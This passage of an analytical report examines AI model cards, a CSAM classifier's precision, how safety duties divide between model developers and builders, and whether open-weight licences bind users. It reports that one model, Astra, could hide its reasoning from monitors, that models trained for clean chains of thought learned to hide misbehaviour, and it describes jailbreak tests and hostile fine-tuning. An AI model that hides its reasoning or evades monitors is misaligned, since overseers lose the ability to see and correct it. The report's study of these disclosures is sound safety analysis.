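| Abusive images per million | Correct flags | Missed | False flags | Precision |
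|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 46% |
| 300 | 255 | 45 | 100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 100 | 89% |

The classifier is equally good in every row, but its precision rises with prevalence. The number of harmless images hardly changes, so false flags stay at about 100 while correct flags increase. At a family photo site near the top of the table, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. If the site closed accounts without having a person check first, most of the people it punished would be innocent parents.

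Early results from OpenAI's partners seem consistent with this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) relays that reviewers at fal, which took part in early testing, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. With the error rates assumed here, that precision would correspond to about 300 abusive images per million. A company with less abuse on its service or a lower threshold should not expect the same precision. ROOST notes that OpenAI explains in the card why precision on a prepared test set can be very different from precision on real traffic.

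OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. In the table's second row, the new classifier flags 185 images per million. The older tool would have flagged about 356 to find the same 85 abusive images, so reviewers would have looked at 171 more harmless ones. A service with ten million uploads a day would have about 1,850 images to review daily instead of 3,560.

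That estimate was in the news coverage, so a platform could have roughly planned its staffing without the card, but it could not have accounted for the difference by race. Out of 100 abusive images tagged as Black, the classifier would miss about 39, compared with 10 to 16 in the other groups. A platform that knows this can lower its threshold and accept more false flags, or add a second classifier and have people check a sample of the images the first one passed. Without the figure, it might take a low number of flags as a sign that few Black children were at risk.

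OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that the company has not tested it on video. A video service therefore needs another tool for now. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, names two that cover video: Safer, from the nonprofit Thorn, and Google's Content Safety API.

Buyers of child-safety classifiers have had very little of this information. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some vendors train on real abuse images, while others use proxies such as estimated age. A proxy can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden. Trust-and-safety engineers typically could not find out which method a vendor used, let alone how often its classifier missed AI-generated images.

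Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap between racial groups and detailing the trade-off between precision and recall. Their group includes Margaret Mitchell, who helped invent the model card, and Camille François of ROOST, so one would expect them to favour publication. They still want OpenAI to investigate why the classifier misses more images of Black children and to show improvement. They also object to the use of US racial categories, which do not measure physical appearance. Their largest complaint is that other vendors publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is unusually biased or better than the rest. According to ROOST, OpenAI also uses the card to call for shared, independent benchmarks.

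These calculations would not be possible from a summary score such as F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* uses F1 to compare OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier with other models. Both sizes of the classifier scored 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation test, which is useful to know because the smaller one is cheaper to run. But a classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall has the same F1 as one that flags only harmful content but misses a third of it, even though a platform would staff and supervise the two quite differently.

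### Are cards just publicity?

The Astra launch gives some support to a sceptic who could say that companies publish cards to look responsible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever" on FOX Business. The card opens with seven points, several of which begin with the claim that Astra is safer or more robust than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats those points almost word for word for the general public, but lacks the card's sentence referring readers to the limits of the alignment tests. One of those limits is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. OpenAI may have added the sentence when it revised the card on 9 September, but many more people will presumably read the shorter overview.

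Companies also disclose findings against their own interest, so the objection is only partly right. Android Central's report on Astra opened with the model's ability to hide its reasoning from OpenAI's monitors, which was probably not the coverage OpenAI wanted. OpenAI has also published its correction to the HealthBench scores and the low detection rate for images of Black children. It could have left these out if it wanted only good press.

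Outsiders can also check some of the statements in a card. Anyone with access to Astra can ask it to write an exploit and see whether it refuses. A platform can run the CSAM classifier for a month and count how many flags its reviewers confirm, though measuring how many images the classifier missed is much harder. If OpenAI has misreported its joint tests with Gray Swan, Gray Swan can say so publicly, provided its contract allows it.

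Readers have to take other statements on trust. OpenAI reports that it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are internal, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether Astra misbehaved less or hid it better. Customers also have no way to check OpenAI's statements that it encrypts stored copies of the model and monitors all of Astra's use of tools, though these may well be true.

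When a builder can repeat a card's test on its own product, the card gives it a starting figure and a method. For claims it cannot test, the builder should avoid designs that would be dangerous if the developer were wrong. For example, a firm that gives an Astra agent access to customer accounts should keep its own log of what the agent does, even though OpenAI reports that it also monitors the agent.

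## How do the documents divide safety duties?

A firm that builds on someone else's model needs to know which safety work the developer has done and which it has left to others. Developers rarely list this in one place, so the firm has to piece it together from the licence and the model card's introduction and notes on limitations. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss is a good first example because OpenAI also sells hosted models and explains how the open-weight ones differ.

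### What OpenAI kept and what it passed on

OpenAI warns that "some contexts" require extra safeguards, but does not name those contexts. It also leaves other organisations to decide how to keep their systems safe, so they take on nearly all safety duties once they download the model.

OpenAI kept the safety work it could finish before release. It filtered the training text, taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Without retraining, the model did not reach the threshold in any of them, but anyone with the weights can retrain it.

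OpenAI therefore simulated a skilled attacker with good training software, a large computing budget and the means to collect data on harmful subjects. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. For the biology version, it then trained the model to browse the web and gave it expert data relevant to biological risks. For the cybersecurity version, it used practice exercises in which the model has to break into a system. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version had reached "High".

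OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were released during testing. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI thought the release was unlikely to advance the field significantly. On a test of long questions about biological threats, OpenAI gave a web browser to its own models but not to the rivals, which if anything made gpt-oss look more dangerous. A weakness of this reasoning is that if every developer compares its model only with the best open one already available, a series of releases could greatly increase the danger even though each adds little.

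OpenAI had outsiders review the method: the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had labelled urgent. No ordinary customer could have done this work, because it required OpenAI's own training software and specialists in two dangerous fields, and it had to happen before anyone else had the weights.

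However, the hostile training covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For more common harms such as harassment and fraud, builders have results only for the unmodified models. OpenAI also tells builders to filter or summarise gpt-oss's chain of thought before showing it to users, because it can contain invented facts, as well as language that OpenAI would not allow in an answer. OpenAI chose not to train gpt-oss to keep its chain of thought clean because it had found that models trained this way can learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

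Builders may also rely too heavily on written instructions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give first priority to the system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), then to the product developer's instructions, then to the user's, so that a host and a builder could each set limits. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbade it. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI acknowledges that builders may be less able to prevent jailbreaks this way than OpenAI is with o4-mini, but adds that they can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the attacks they meet. Builders without the skill to do that have to rely on filters.

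### Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5

Meta explains in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the original card for Llama 4, that it trains the model to handle "a standard set of risks". Developers are then "in the driver seat" to define their own policies and add the safeguards their product needs. Meta kept much the same kind of work for itself as OpenAI did. It ran red-team exercises, had experts assess risks to children, and tested whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also pays people who find bugs.

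Meta states some limits of its testing precisely, which helps builders see where the testing stops. For example, it tested Llama 4 on prompts with up to five images, and a builder whose product accepts more images or adds a language takes responsibility for the extra risks. It is easier to overlook that, for common products such as chatbots, Meta tested Llama together with Llama Guard 3, which filtered the prompts and answers. A firm that runs the weights without a filter cannot assume that Meta's findings apply to its product.

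Meta describes the builder as free to choose in the card, but the licence on the same page is harsher and makes the builder liable for the choice. Users are "solely responsible" for deciding whether Llama is suitable for their purpose, and they assume the risks. They also agree to protect Meta against claims that other people bring over their use of the model. If a customer sued Meta over a Llama product's output, the firm behind the product would have promised to bear the cost, although a court might not enforce every such promise.

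Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* is a card for an open-weight model that the French company released on 29 April 2026, according to its *Mistral Medium 3.0* page, which also covers later versions. The card has benchmark scores for coding and reasoning, recommended settings and long passages of sample code, but no safety test results or advice on guardrails. Its only rule about conduct forbids uses that violate other people's rights, and Mistral does not state who should test or filter anything.

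Readers may assume that Mistral's model card contains what they expect to find there. ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, attributes to Mistral a sentence giving downstream deployers "primary responsibility" for safety controls. The card on Hugging Face has no such sentence, and ConductAtlas labels the finding as an inference, based partly on the usual conventions for open-weight cards. The inference is probably right in practice, since only the firm running the model can add controls. But Mistral gives that firm far less to work with than Meta gives Llama builders or OpenAI gives gpt-oss builders.

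Mistral is much more explicit with customers of its hosted service. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require anyone who uses its products on their own infrastructure to follow its usage policy. However, the November 2025 version of that policy, Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), excludes the company's open-source models and products that run on customers' or partners' servers. Mistral AI (2026) makes customers who run its products on their own infrastructure solely responsible for configuring it. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers with access to confidential weights to notify the company immediately if those weights leak. The Medium 3.5 card makes no comparable request for reports of harmful output, although such reports are among the few ways Mistral could learn how people misuse a model it has given away.

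Cloud hosts add their own terms. NVIDIA, for example, offers Medium 3.5 through a trial service with separate terms. On its *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* page, NVIDIA states that it neither owns nor developed the model and refers readers to Mistral's card. The disclaimer is accurate, but the card on Hugging Face contains no safety results.

### The Partnership on AI's scheme

Companies wrote these clauses about their own models, but the Partnership on AI tried to set out a division of labour for the whole industry. Its October 2023 guidance gave different advice depending on how capable the model is and how the developer releases it. The Partnership advised developers of the most advanced models, such as those that can act by running commands online, to start with restricted access and consider open release only once they were confident in their risk management.

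Srikumar and colleagues extended this work to open models after an April 2024 workshop that the Partnership on AI held with GitHub. They list 15 measures and name the primary actors for each. The table shows how often each role appears as a primary actor. The counts add up to more than 15 because several measures have more than one primary actor.

| Role | Measures as a primary actor | Examples |
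|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 12 | Filter training data, test before release, publish guidance |
| Application developer | 6 | Monitor users, label AI-generated content |
| Hosting service | 5 | Moderate hosted models, act on violations |
| Model adapter | 1 | Add safety measures for a particular use |

The scheme leaves the model developer with more duties than a reader of the Llama licence would expect, but some of them are hard to carry out for an open model. Srikumar and colleagues make providers primarily responsible for monitoring misuse, but acknowledge that providers may see little of what happens after release. They suggest that providers watch public forums and social media and give people a way to report problems. A developer may learn of a popular jailbreak this way, but will miss a person who quietly uses the model for fraud.

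Adapters have the fewest duties, which seems too lenient because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Srikumar and colleagues do give them a secondary role in seven other measures, and think policymakers may need to pay them closer attention as this part of the industry matures. Hosts have only a secondary role in monitoring, even though Srikumar and colleagues want a host that runs models on its own servers to monitor their use directly. A host that only offers downloads can do less. It can remove a model or make it harder to find, but penalties depend on user accounts, so they affect uploaders more than downloaders. It could also review each model's documentation before accepting the model, but might then look more like a publisher than a neutral platform.

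The scheme works best when several parties can interrupt the same harm. Srikumar and colleagues give the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The model provider can screen the training data, and an adapter can add filters. A host can remove models tailored to produce such images. An application developer can detect the images and let users report them, and a social media company can limit their spread. If someone runs a modified model at home, no application developer is involved and the filters may be gone. Only the provider's data screening and the social media company's limits then remain, unless a host removes the model before the person finds it.

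### The Berkeley principle

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that can also settle cases that a list doesn't cover. Under this rule, an organisation should take on a safety task if it has enough information or capability to do something constructive about the risk, or the opportunity to develop that capability. It should also take on the task if it is substantially better placed in these respects than others in the chain.

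Either condition is enough, so two organisations can have the same duty, and neither is excused because the other has it too. The opportunity to develop a capability also counts, so a firm that could easily learn to test its product still has the duty if it never learns.

Barrett and colleagues assign developers the tests that require access to the training data or the model. Developers should also anticipate misuse and tell builders what they need to know. Builders should assess the risks of their own application, ask for any information they lack, and report serious flaws to the developer. Adapters who substantially fine-tune a model should also consider following the guidance for developers, since a fine-tuned model often has abilities that the original lacked. They have more to do under this scheme than under the Partnership on AI's.

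The rule is easy to apply when one party has both the knowledge and the control. A builder, for example, knows who its customers are and decides what they see, so it should write the product's content policy. The rule is harder to apply when one company knows about a problem and another has to fix it.

A mistake in the files for Medium 3.5 illustrates this, though it affected performance rather than safety. Mistral AI published a configuration file with an error that made the model perform worse on long texts, then corrected its own copy. But some people had already used the faulty file to convert the model into another format, and their versions would keep the error until someone redid the conversion. The Hugging Face page listed 34 compressed versions and about 91,000 downloads in a month. If the mistake had weakened the model's refusals, Mistral would have known about the danger, but thousands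 of people outside the company would have had to act on it.

Under the Berkeley rule, Mistral should announce the fix and operators should install it. Neither duty ensures that operators see the announcement, and those who miss it have no reason to act. The hosting provider or the developer could sometimes warn operators directly. To download Llama 4 from Hugging Face, for example, people must give their legal name, date of birth and organisation. A company with such records has the opportunity to develop a warning service, and the rule would seem to require one. The service would still not reach anyone who got the weights from a friend.

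A company that hosts models for other firms faces the opposite problem, since it may see a dangerous-looking question without knowing whether a chemistry teacher or a 14-year-old asked it. The product's builder may know who is asking but sees only its own customers, while the host could notice one person trying the same thing in several products. The rule gives both a duty to monitor because each has enough information to do something useful. It does not settle who should act first or how much of their customers' private conversations they may read.

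Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers start with restricted or staged access, even if they plan an open release, because nobody can recall released weights. This is the best answer to a developer that says it has no control over released weights. Before release, the developer had both the knowledge and the control, so it had a duty then to find out what attackers could do with the weights. OpenAI accepted that duty, at least for the gravest risks, when it did its hostile fine-tuning.

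### A homework helper for teenagers

Suppose three people start a company that helps students aged 13 to 17 with their homework. They could use OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra through its API, or run one of the open-weight gpt-oss models on their own servers. The table shows who would do the main safety work in each case. The last column lists work on the open-weight model that nobody has clearly taken on.

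| Duty | Hosted (GPT-6 Astra) | Open-weight (gpt-oss) | Nobody's duty with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk testing | OpenAI tests the model, including for under-18s. The firm tests the app | OpenAI tested the model. The firm tests the app | Testing the model for teenage users before release |
| Filtering | OpenAI and the firm | The firm | Filtering copies that students run at home |
| Age protection | OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it knows or predicts to be minors. The firm does the rest | The firm | Making sure that other apps on the same model check ages |
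| Abuse monitoring | OpenAI and the firm | The firm | Noticing an abuser who moves from one app to another |
| Incident response | OpenAI can change or suspend the model. The firm deals with the student | The firm | Warning everyone who runs a faulty copy |

The open-weight version gives the firm more to do from the first day, starting with choosing a model. The smaller gpt-oss-20b is cheaper to run, since the larger model needs a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. But OpenAI tested both on deliberately difficult conversations that resemble real traffic. When the user expressed an intention to self-harm, the smaller model gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time and the larger one 5.0%. The rates should be lower in ordinary use, but the difference is a good reason for an app with teenage users to pay for the larger model.

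Without web access, even the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, incorrectly answered 78.2% of the questions in OpenAI's set of 4,000 short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b incorrectly answered 91.4%. School questions may well be easier, but the firm should still connect either model to a textbook or a search tool.

A homework app also has an unusual reason to show the model's reasoning, because students need to see how to reach an answer. With gpt-oss, the firm should hide the raw chain of thought and ask the model to write out the steps in its answer. The firm would probably also instruct the model to explain essays without writing them. Students will try to persuade the model to ignore that instruction, and the smaller model failed 36% of the time in the "access granted" test. The firm should therefore use a separate filter to check answers for finished essays.

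Meta's Llama 4 card includes a sample system message that describes the model as a companion that can offer emotional support and need not be respectful when a user asks for something rude. Meta presents the message as a template for builders to adapt. It may suit a chatbot for adults, but a firm in a hurry could paste it unchanged into an app for 13-year-olds.

Suppose a student writes at eleven at night that they want to hurt themselves. If the app runs on Astra, OpenAI's training and safeguards may produce a careful reply, but OpenAI probably doesn't know the student's name or school, while the firm may know both. If the app runs on gpt-oss, the firm also has to make sure that the reply is safe and that its software notices the message. With either model, somebody has to decide whether to contact a parent, and all three employees may be asleep. The hosted model reduces the firm's technical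 work, but it doesn't provide a person who knows the student and can respond.

### Are developers passing on too much?

Developers have a good reason to leave some decisions to builders, since some risks are easier to address once the product is known, as Meta argued in 2023. Products also need their own safety measures whether the underlying model is open or closed. Srikumar and colleagues think an open model probably does not make the applications built on it more toxic or biased than a closed one would.

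But a builder may know what its users need and still be unable to provide it, as New America warned in 2023. Srikumar and colleagues point to studies suggesting that no one may take responsibility when the chain is complicated, and add that poor documentation can make this worse. Our three-person firm can decide that its app should refuse to discuss methods of self-harm, but it would struggle to test thousands of ways a teenager might ask about them. It also cannot inspect the training data to see what the model has learned about the subject.

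Leaving all such testing to builders is also wasteful. If 500 firms make study apps with gpt-oss, each needs to know how the unmodified model responds to teenagers. OpenAI could run those tests once and publish the results, as it later did for Astra. Each firm would then need to test only what it had changed.

Under the Berkeley principle, the homework firm should set its content rules, establish its users' ages and plan for emergencies. The developer should test the model it releases and explain the weaknesses it finds, including those that affect users it did not have in mind but could easily have foreseen. OpenAI's gpt-oss card comes reasonably close, apart from its lack of tests for minors, while Mistral's card for Medium 3.5 falls well short. Meta's card is closer to the principle than Meta's licence, which puts all the risk on the user regardless of who could have prevented the harm.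 Such terms are common, and a company that gives a model away understandably wants to avoid lawsuits, but a disclaimer does not enable a small firm to find a flaw that Meta missed.

The public seems to put more responsibility on companies and governments than on users. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. They asked an open-ended question about who should address the potential harms of generative AI, then categorized the answers. Governments or regulators came up in 48.9% of answers and AI companies in 46.7%, but end users in only 11.6%. People could name more than one group, and 29.5% thought the responsibility should be shared.

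Respondents often thought AI companies were best placed to act because, as one put it, "They built it." Respondents wanted governments to make sure the companies did act. Those who mentioned users mostly expected them to check answers and think about when to use AI at all. Li and colleagues doubt that this is always fair, since users get little accessible information about what most models can't do. Some respondents made a similar point, and one wanted everyone who uses AI to receive a disclosure of its possible harms. Model cards rarely serve that purpose, because developers write them mainly for builders and researchers.

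These figures don't represent the whole country. Li and colleagues recruited people online with a title that mentioned generative AI, and 93% of the respondents already used it. They also cite an earlier US survey by David and colleagues, in which people gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than corporations. The results may conflict because the questions or samples differed. Li and colleagues report a single figure for "AI corporations", so their results don't show how people would divide responsibility between companies, such as whether a parent would blame OpenAI or the three-person firm for a dangerous answer in the homework app.

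## Can acceptable use policies and licences bind downstream users?

It is uncertain whether Meta has a legal right to enforce its Llama licence and acceptable use policy against users. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot cut off access and can stop a forbidden use only by persuading people or suing them. Most published legal argument concerns the United States.

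### Where developers put the restrictions

The most direct way to bind downstream users is to write the restrictions into a custom licence. Meta makes its use policy part of the Llama 4 licence, and a user who breaks the policy can lose the licence. Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) work the same way. BigScience, an international research group, wrote one for its language model BLOOM, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came with another.

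Chae and colleagues put Google's Gemma models in a different group, in which the developer publishes a separate policy and cites it in the model card. For models released before Gemma 4, however, the policy has a firmer legal basis than a citation. The *Gemma Terms of Use* incorporate it by reference, which makes it part of the agreement. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also reserves Google's right to update the policy, so Google could forbid a product that a firm had already built on Gemma.

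Alibaba does the least to connect its usage policy to its models. It releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes the policy on its website. When Chae and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face in January 2026, neither the model cards nor the licences mentioned the policy, so a developer could read both without learning that Alibaba had restricted how the models could be used.

OpenAI's gpt-oss falls between the Gemma and Qwen arrangements. On its help page, OpenAI describes the Apache 2.0 licence as allowing broad use "subject to our gpt-oss usage policy". Readers of that page learn of the policy, but the standard text of Apache 2.0 contains no such condition.

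| Model | Licence | Where the use restrictions are |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | In a policy that is part of the licence |
| Stable Diffusion | A RAIL | In the licence |
| DeepSeek models, except distilled ones | DeepSeek's own | In an attachment to the licence |
| Gemma models before Gemma 4 | Google's own terms | In a separate policy that the terms incorporate |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
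| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | In a separate policy that OpenAI mentions on its help page |
| Qwen | Mostly Apache 2.0 | In a separate policy on Alibaba's website |

Google and Meta have recently released models on more permissive terms. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), which announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, says developers can build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer four months later. Permissive terms save a business the cost of having lawyers study an unfamiliar licence, but under them the business makes no promise about how it will use the model.

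Google still sets rules for people who use Gemma 4 on its servers. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what the rules allowed, and a respondent explained that use through Google's API falls under the API terms and a prohibited use policy. Someone who downloads the same model gets it under Apache 2.0.

### Has the user agreed to anything?

A contract needs assent, meaning that each side must agree to it or behave in a way that a court will treat as agreement. Chae and colleagues doubt that a policy placed beside a permissive licence meets this test. A licence such as Apache 2.0 is a one-sided grant of permission, so nobody has to sign or click anything to receive it. A use policy depends on the user promising something in return, but the user may not know that the policy exists.

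US courts are wary of "browsewrap", terms that a website links to and treats as accepted by anyone who uses the site. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), which Chae and colleagues cite, an appeals court refused to enforce such terms against an online shopper. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that most licences resemble browsewrap, since sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub show the licence as a link or a small icon among many others.

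A developer can largely solve this problem for the first download. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, find that a conspicuous link on a site's front page is usually enough for US courts. Meta goes further and makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official repository. The argument about assent is therefore strong against Qwen's policy but weak against Llama's, at least for people who get the model from Meta. However, people regularly upload copies of open models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a third-party site that offered Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page.

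Apache 2.0 also conflicts with any use policy placed beside it. It gives everyone perpetual, irrevocable rights to copy, modify and redistribute the work, and none of its conditions for redistribution, such as including a copy of the licence, rules out particular uses. If Alibaba accused a firm of breaking the Qwen policy, the firm could answer that Alibaba had already given it permission. OpenAI has a somewhat stronger position with gpt-oss because it publicly describes the licence as subject to its policy. But a firm that received the model with only the standard Apache text could reasonably say that it had never accepted that condition.

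### Is there anything to license?

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A film studio can set conditions on the use of a film because copying it without permission infringes copyright. If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, so a developer gains little by threatening to withdraw it.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in the United States. The US Copyright Office requires a human author. It compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how the prompt is carried out. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Engineers choose the data and methods, but a largely automatic process sets the billions of weights. Weights are also functional, and copyright does not cover procedures or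 methods of operation.

The best objection is that companies own copyright in compiled programs, which are also long strings of ones and zeros that people cannot read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. This seems right for most of a model, although a court might give engineers more credit for the later stages of training, when they deliberately shape how the model behaves. Chae and colleagues also think copyright in weights is unlikely, but note the lack of settled precedent.

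Developers' other possible copyright arguments are weaker. A company could describe its model as a database of its training data, but it usually does not own that data, and AI companies facing copyright suits tend to argue that their models rarely store the works they learned from. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can switch to other software that does the same job.

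Even if a court found that copyright protects model weights, a developer might not be able to sue for copyright infringement when someone uses the model in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley cite *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, in which an appeals court required a connection between the broken licence term and a right that copyright protects, such as copying. The RAIL for Stable Diffusion forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". That term concerns what people do with the model's output, so a developer might have to sue for breach of contract instead.

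### Which promises might a court enforce?

Contract claims also face pre-emption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, if they assert rights equivalent to copyright. US courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court said that a simple contract between two parties would almost always survive. Another took a stricter view in 2022 and rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court would not let it use its terms of service to control copying instead.

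A federal judge in California reached a similar result in 2024, when X, formerly Twitter, tried to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. X did not own its users' posts, and the judge objected that it was using standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, to build a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had created.

AI developers that forbid people to train competing models on their outputs are in a similar position to Genius. Henderson and Lemley think these terms are the least likely to survive. They think bans on harmful uses are more likely to, because a rule against impersonating a real person or writing malicious code concerns the purpose of the use rather than the copying. In the X case, the judge accepted that state privacy laws would survive for a related reason. A developer that wants an enforceable policy should therefore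 write narrow rules about particular harms and keep them separate from its rules about competitors.

A developer that won in court might still achieve little, because Henderson and Lemley expect developers to have trouble proving how much money a breach cost them. They also suggest that many AI companies have reason to avoid such lawsuits. These companies collected training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, and a ruling that strengthened terms of use could help those websites sue them. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term.

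Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help developers enforce their terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who have lawful access to a computer system do not commit hacking merely by breaking the rules for using it. Henderson and Lemley think a developer would have no hacking claim against a user who removes the filter from its image generator and makes sexual images of a person who has not consented. The user may well have broken other laws, but the developer's terms would add little.

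### Following one restriction from copy to copy

According to Chae and colleagues, Google's policy for the earlier Gemma models restricts sexually explicit content. This restriction is a good test because much sexually explicit writing is legal, so Google's terms may be the only thing that forbids it. Suppose a small publisher accepts the terms, downloads one of these models and fine-tunes it to write romance stories. The restriction also covers any modified version of Gemma, which Google calls a "Model Derivative", so it still applies to the publisher's model even if that model no longer refuses to write sex scenes.

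When the publisher shares its version, Google requires it to include the restrictions in its own agreement as an enforceable provision, tell recipients about them and provide a copy of Google's terms. If the publisher does all this, the next user also agrees to the restriction. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports a criticism of RAILs that applies here, which is that the person who passes on a model need not enforce the restrictions against later users, and the original developer cannot sue those users for violations. Google's terms are a little stronger because they also forbid the publisher from permitting violations by others.

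Suppose the publisher uploads its version of Google's model under the MIT licence without mentioning Google, and a games company downloads it and writes explicit scenes with it. Google's terms cover the model "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", and Google treats any use as acceptance. But a contract binds only people who have agreed to it, and the games company has never seen Google's terms. Google could pursue the publisher for leaving them out. To pursue the games company, Google would probably need copyright in the weights, which it may not have.

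The restriction can also fail to reach users when a company runs the model for them. Google treats offering Gemma through an API as distribution, so a host that has accepted the terms must pass the restriction on to its customers. But if the games company offers the unlabelled version through an API, its customers will not hear of the restriction either.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can produce a model that contains none of the original weights. Google's definition of a derivative also includes a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. If the publisher distils its romance model into a smaller one for phones, the restriction still applies under the agreement.

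However, Google claims no rights in the outputs themselves and does not count them as derivatives. Suppose the publisher posts 100,000 generated stories online, and a student who has never used Gemma trains a model on them. The student has not agreed to Google's terms and has probably copied nothing that Google owns. The restriction almost certainly does not bind the student, even if the student's model writes very much like Gemma.

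DeepSeek's distilled models show why builders should check more than a model's stated licence. A distilled model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, but it may start from the weights of another model, its base. DeepSeek releases its distilled models under the MIT licence, but Chae and colleagues point out that they are also subject to the licences of their base models. A version built on Llama would therefore be subject to Meta's use policy, while one built on an Apache-licensed Qwen model would inherit no use restrictions from its base model's licence. A firm that checked only the MIT licence could unknowingly break Meta's terms.

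Meta has changed its position on distillation. Under the Llama 2 licence, it forbade people to use the model's outputs to improve other large language models. With Llama 3.1, it lifted that ban but required the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama". Later users can see from the name where a model came from, which should at least prompt a careful firm to look for Meta's terms.

### A revised Apache licence

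Chae and colleagues propose resolving the conflict between licence and policy by rewriting Apache 2.0 for AI models. Their draft attaches an acceptable use policy as an exhibit, reusing the one Meta wrote for Llama 4. Users must follow the policy despite the broad rights the licence grants elsewhere, and the developer can end the licence immediately after a serious breach.

Other changes adapt the licence to how people reuse models. The model card replaces the notice file that Apache 2.0 uses for software, and anyone who publishes a modified model must state in a model card that they changed it. Users may train other models on the outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with the original model's name. A new section clarifies that the licence grants no rights in the training data.

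Putting the acceptable use policy in the licence would help a firm that wants to obey the rules. Anyone who passed on the model would have to include the licence, and therefore the policy. A firm could no longer receive a standard permissive licence and miss a policy on another website. Nor could it argue that the licence allowed what the policy forbade.

The draft does much less to bind people who receive a copy without the licence. Chae and colleagues extend the grant from copyright to "intellectual property or other rights", but a developer cannot create a right by offering to license it. One sentence also excludes, presumably by mistake, people who receive the model inside a finished product from the section that grants rights to use it.

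Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will often be impractical, and suggest other ways to make a policy effective. A repository could make people acknowledge the safety information before a download, let users report obvious violations, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures don't depend on copyright in weights, so they may do more good than the new wording. Newman and Sawicki (2026), however, see limited potential in better consent procedures in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. The reforms they discuss include voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

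A more basic objection from supporters of open source is that the revised Apache licence would not be open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of the term, does not accept licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour, for example by forbidding military or medical uses. Chae and colleagues agree that restricting uses conflicts with keeping a licence open source, and conclude that standard open-source licences suit AI models poorly.

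Google's announcement of Gemma 4 suggests why developers may not follow them. Businesses already understand Apache 2.0, and Google advertises this as an advantage. A developer that adopted the revised version would give up that familiarity in exchange for restrictions it might be unable to enforce against the people most likely to cause harm.

### Who decides which uses are acceptable?

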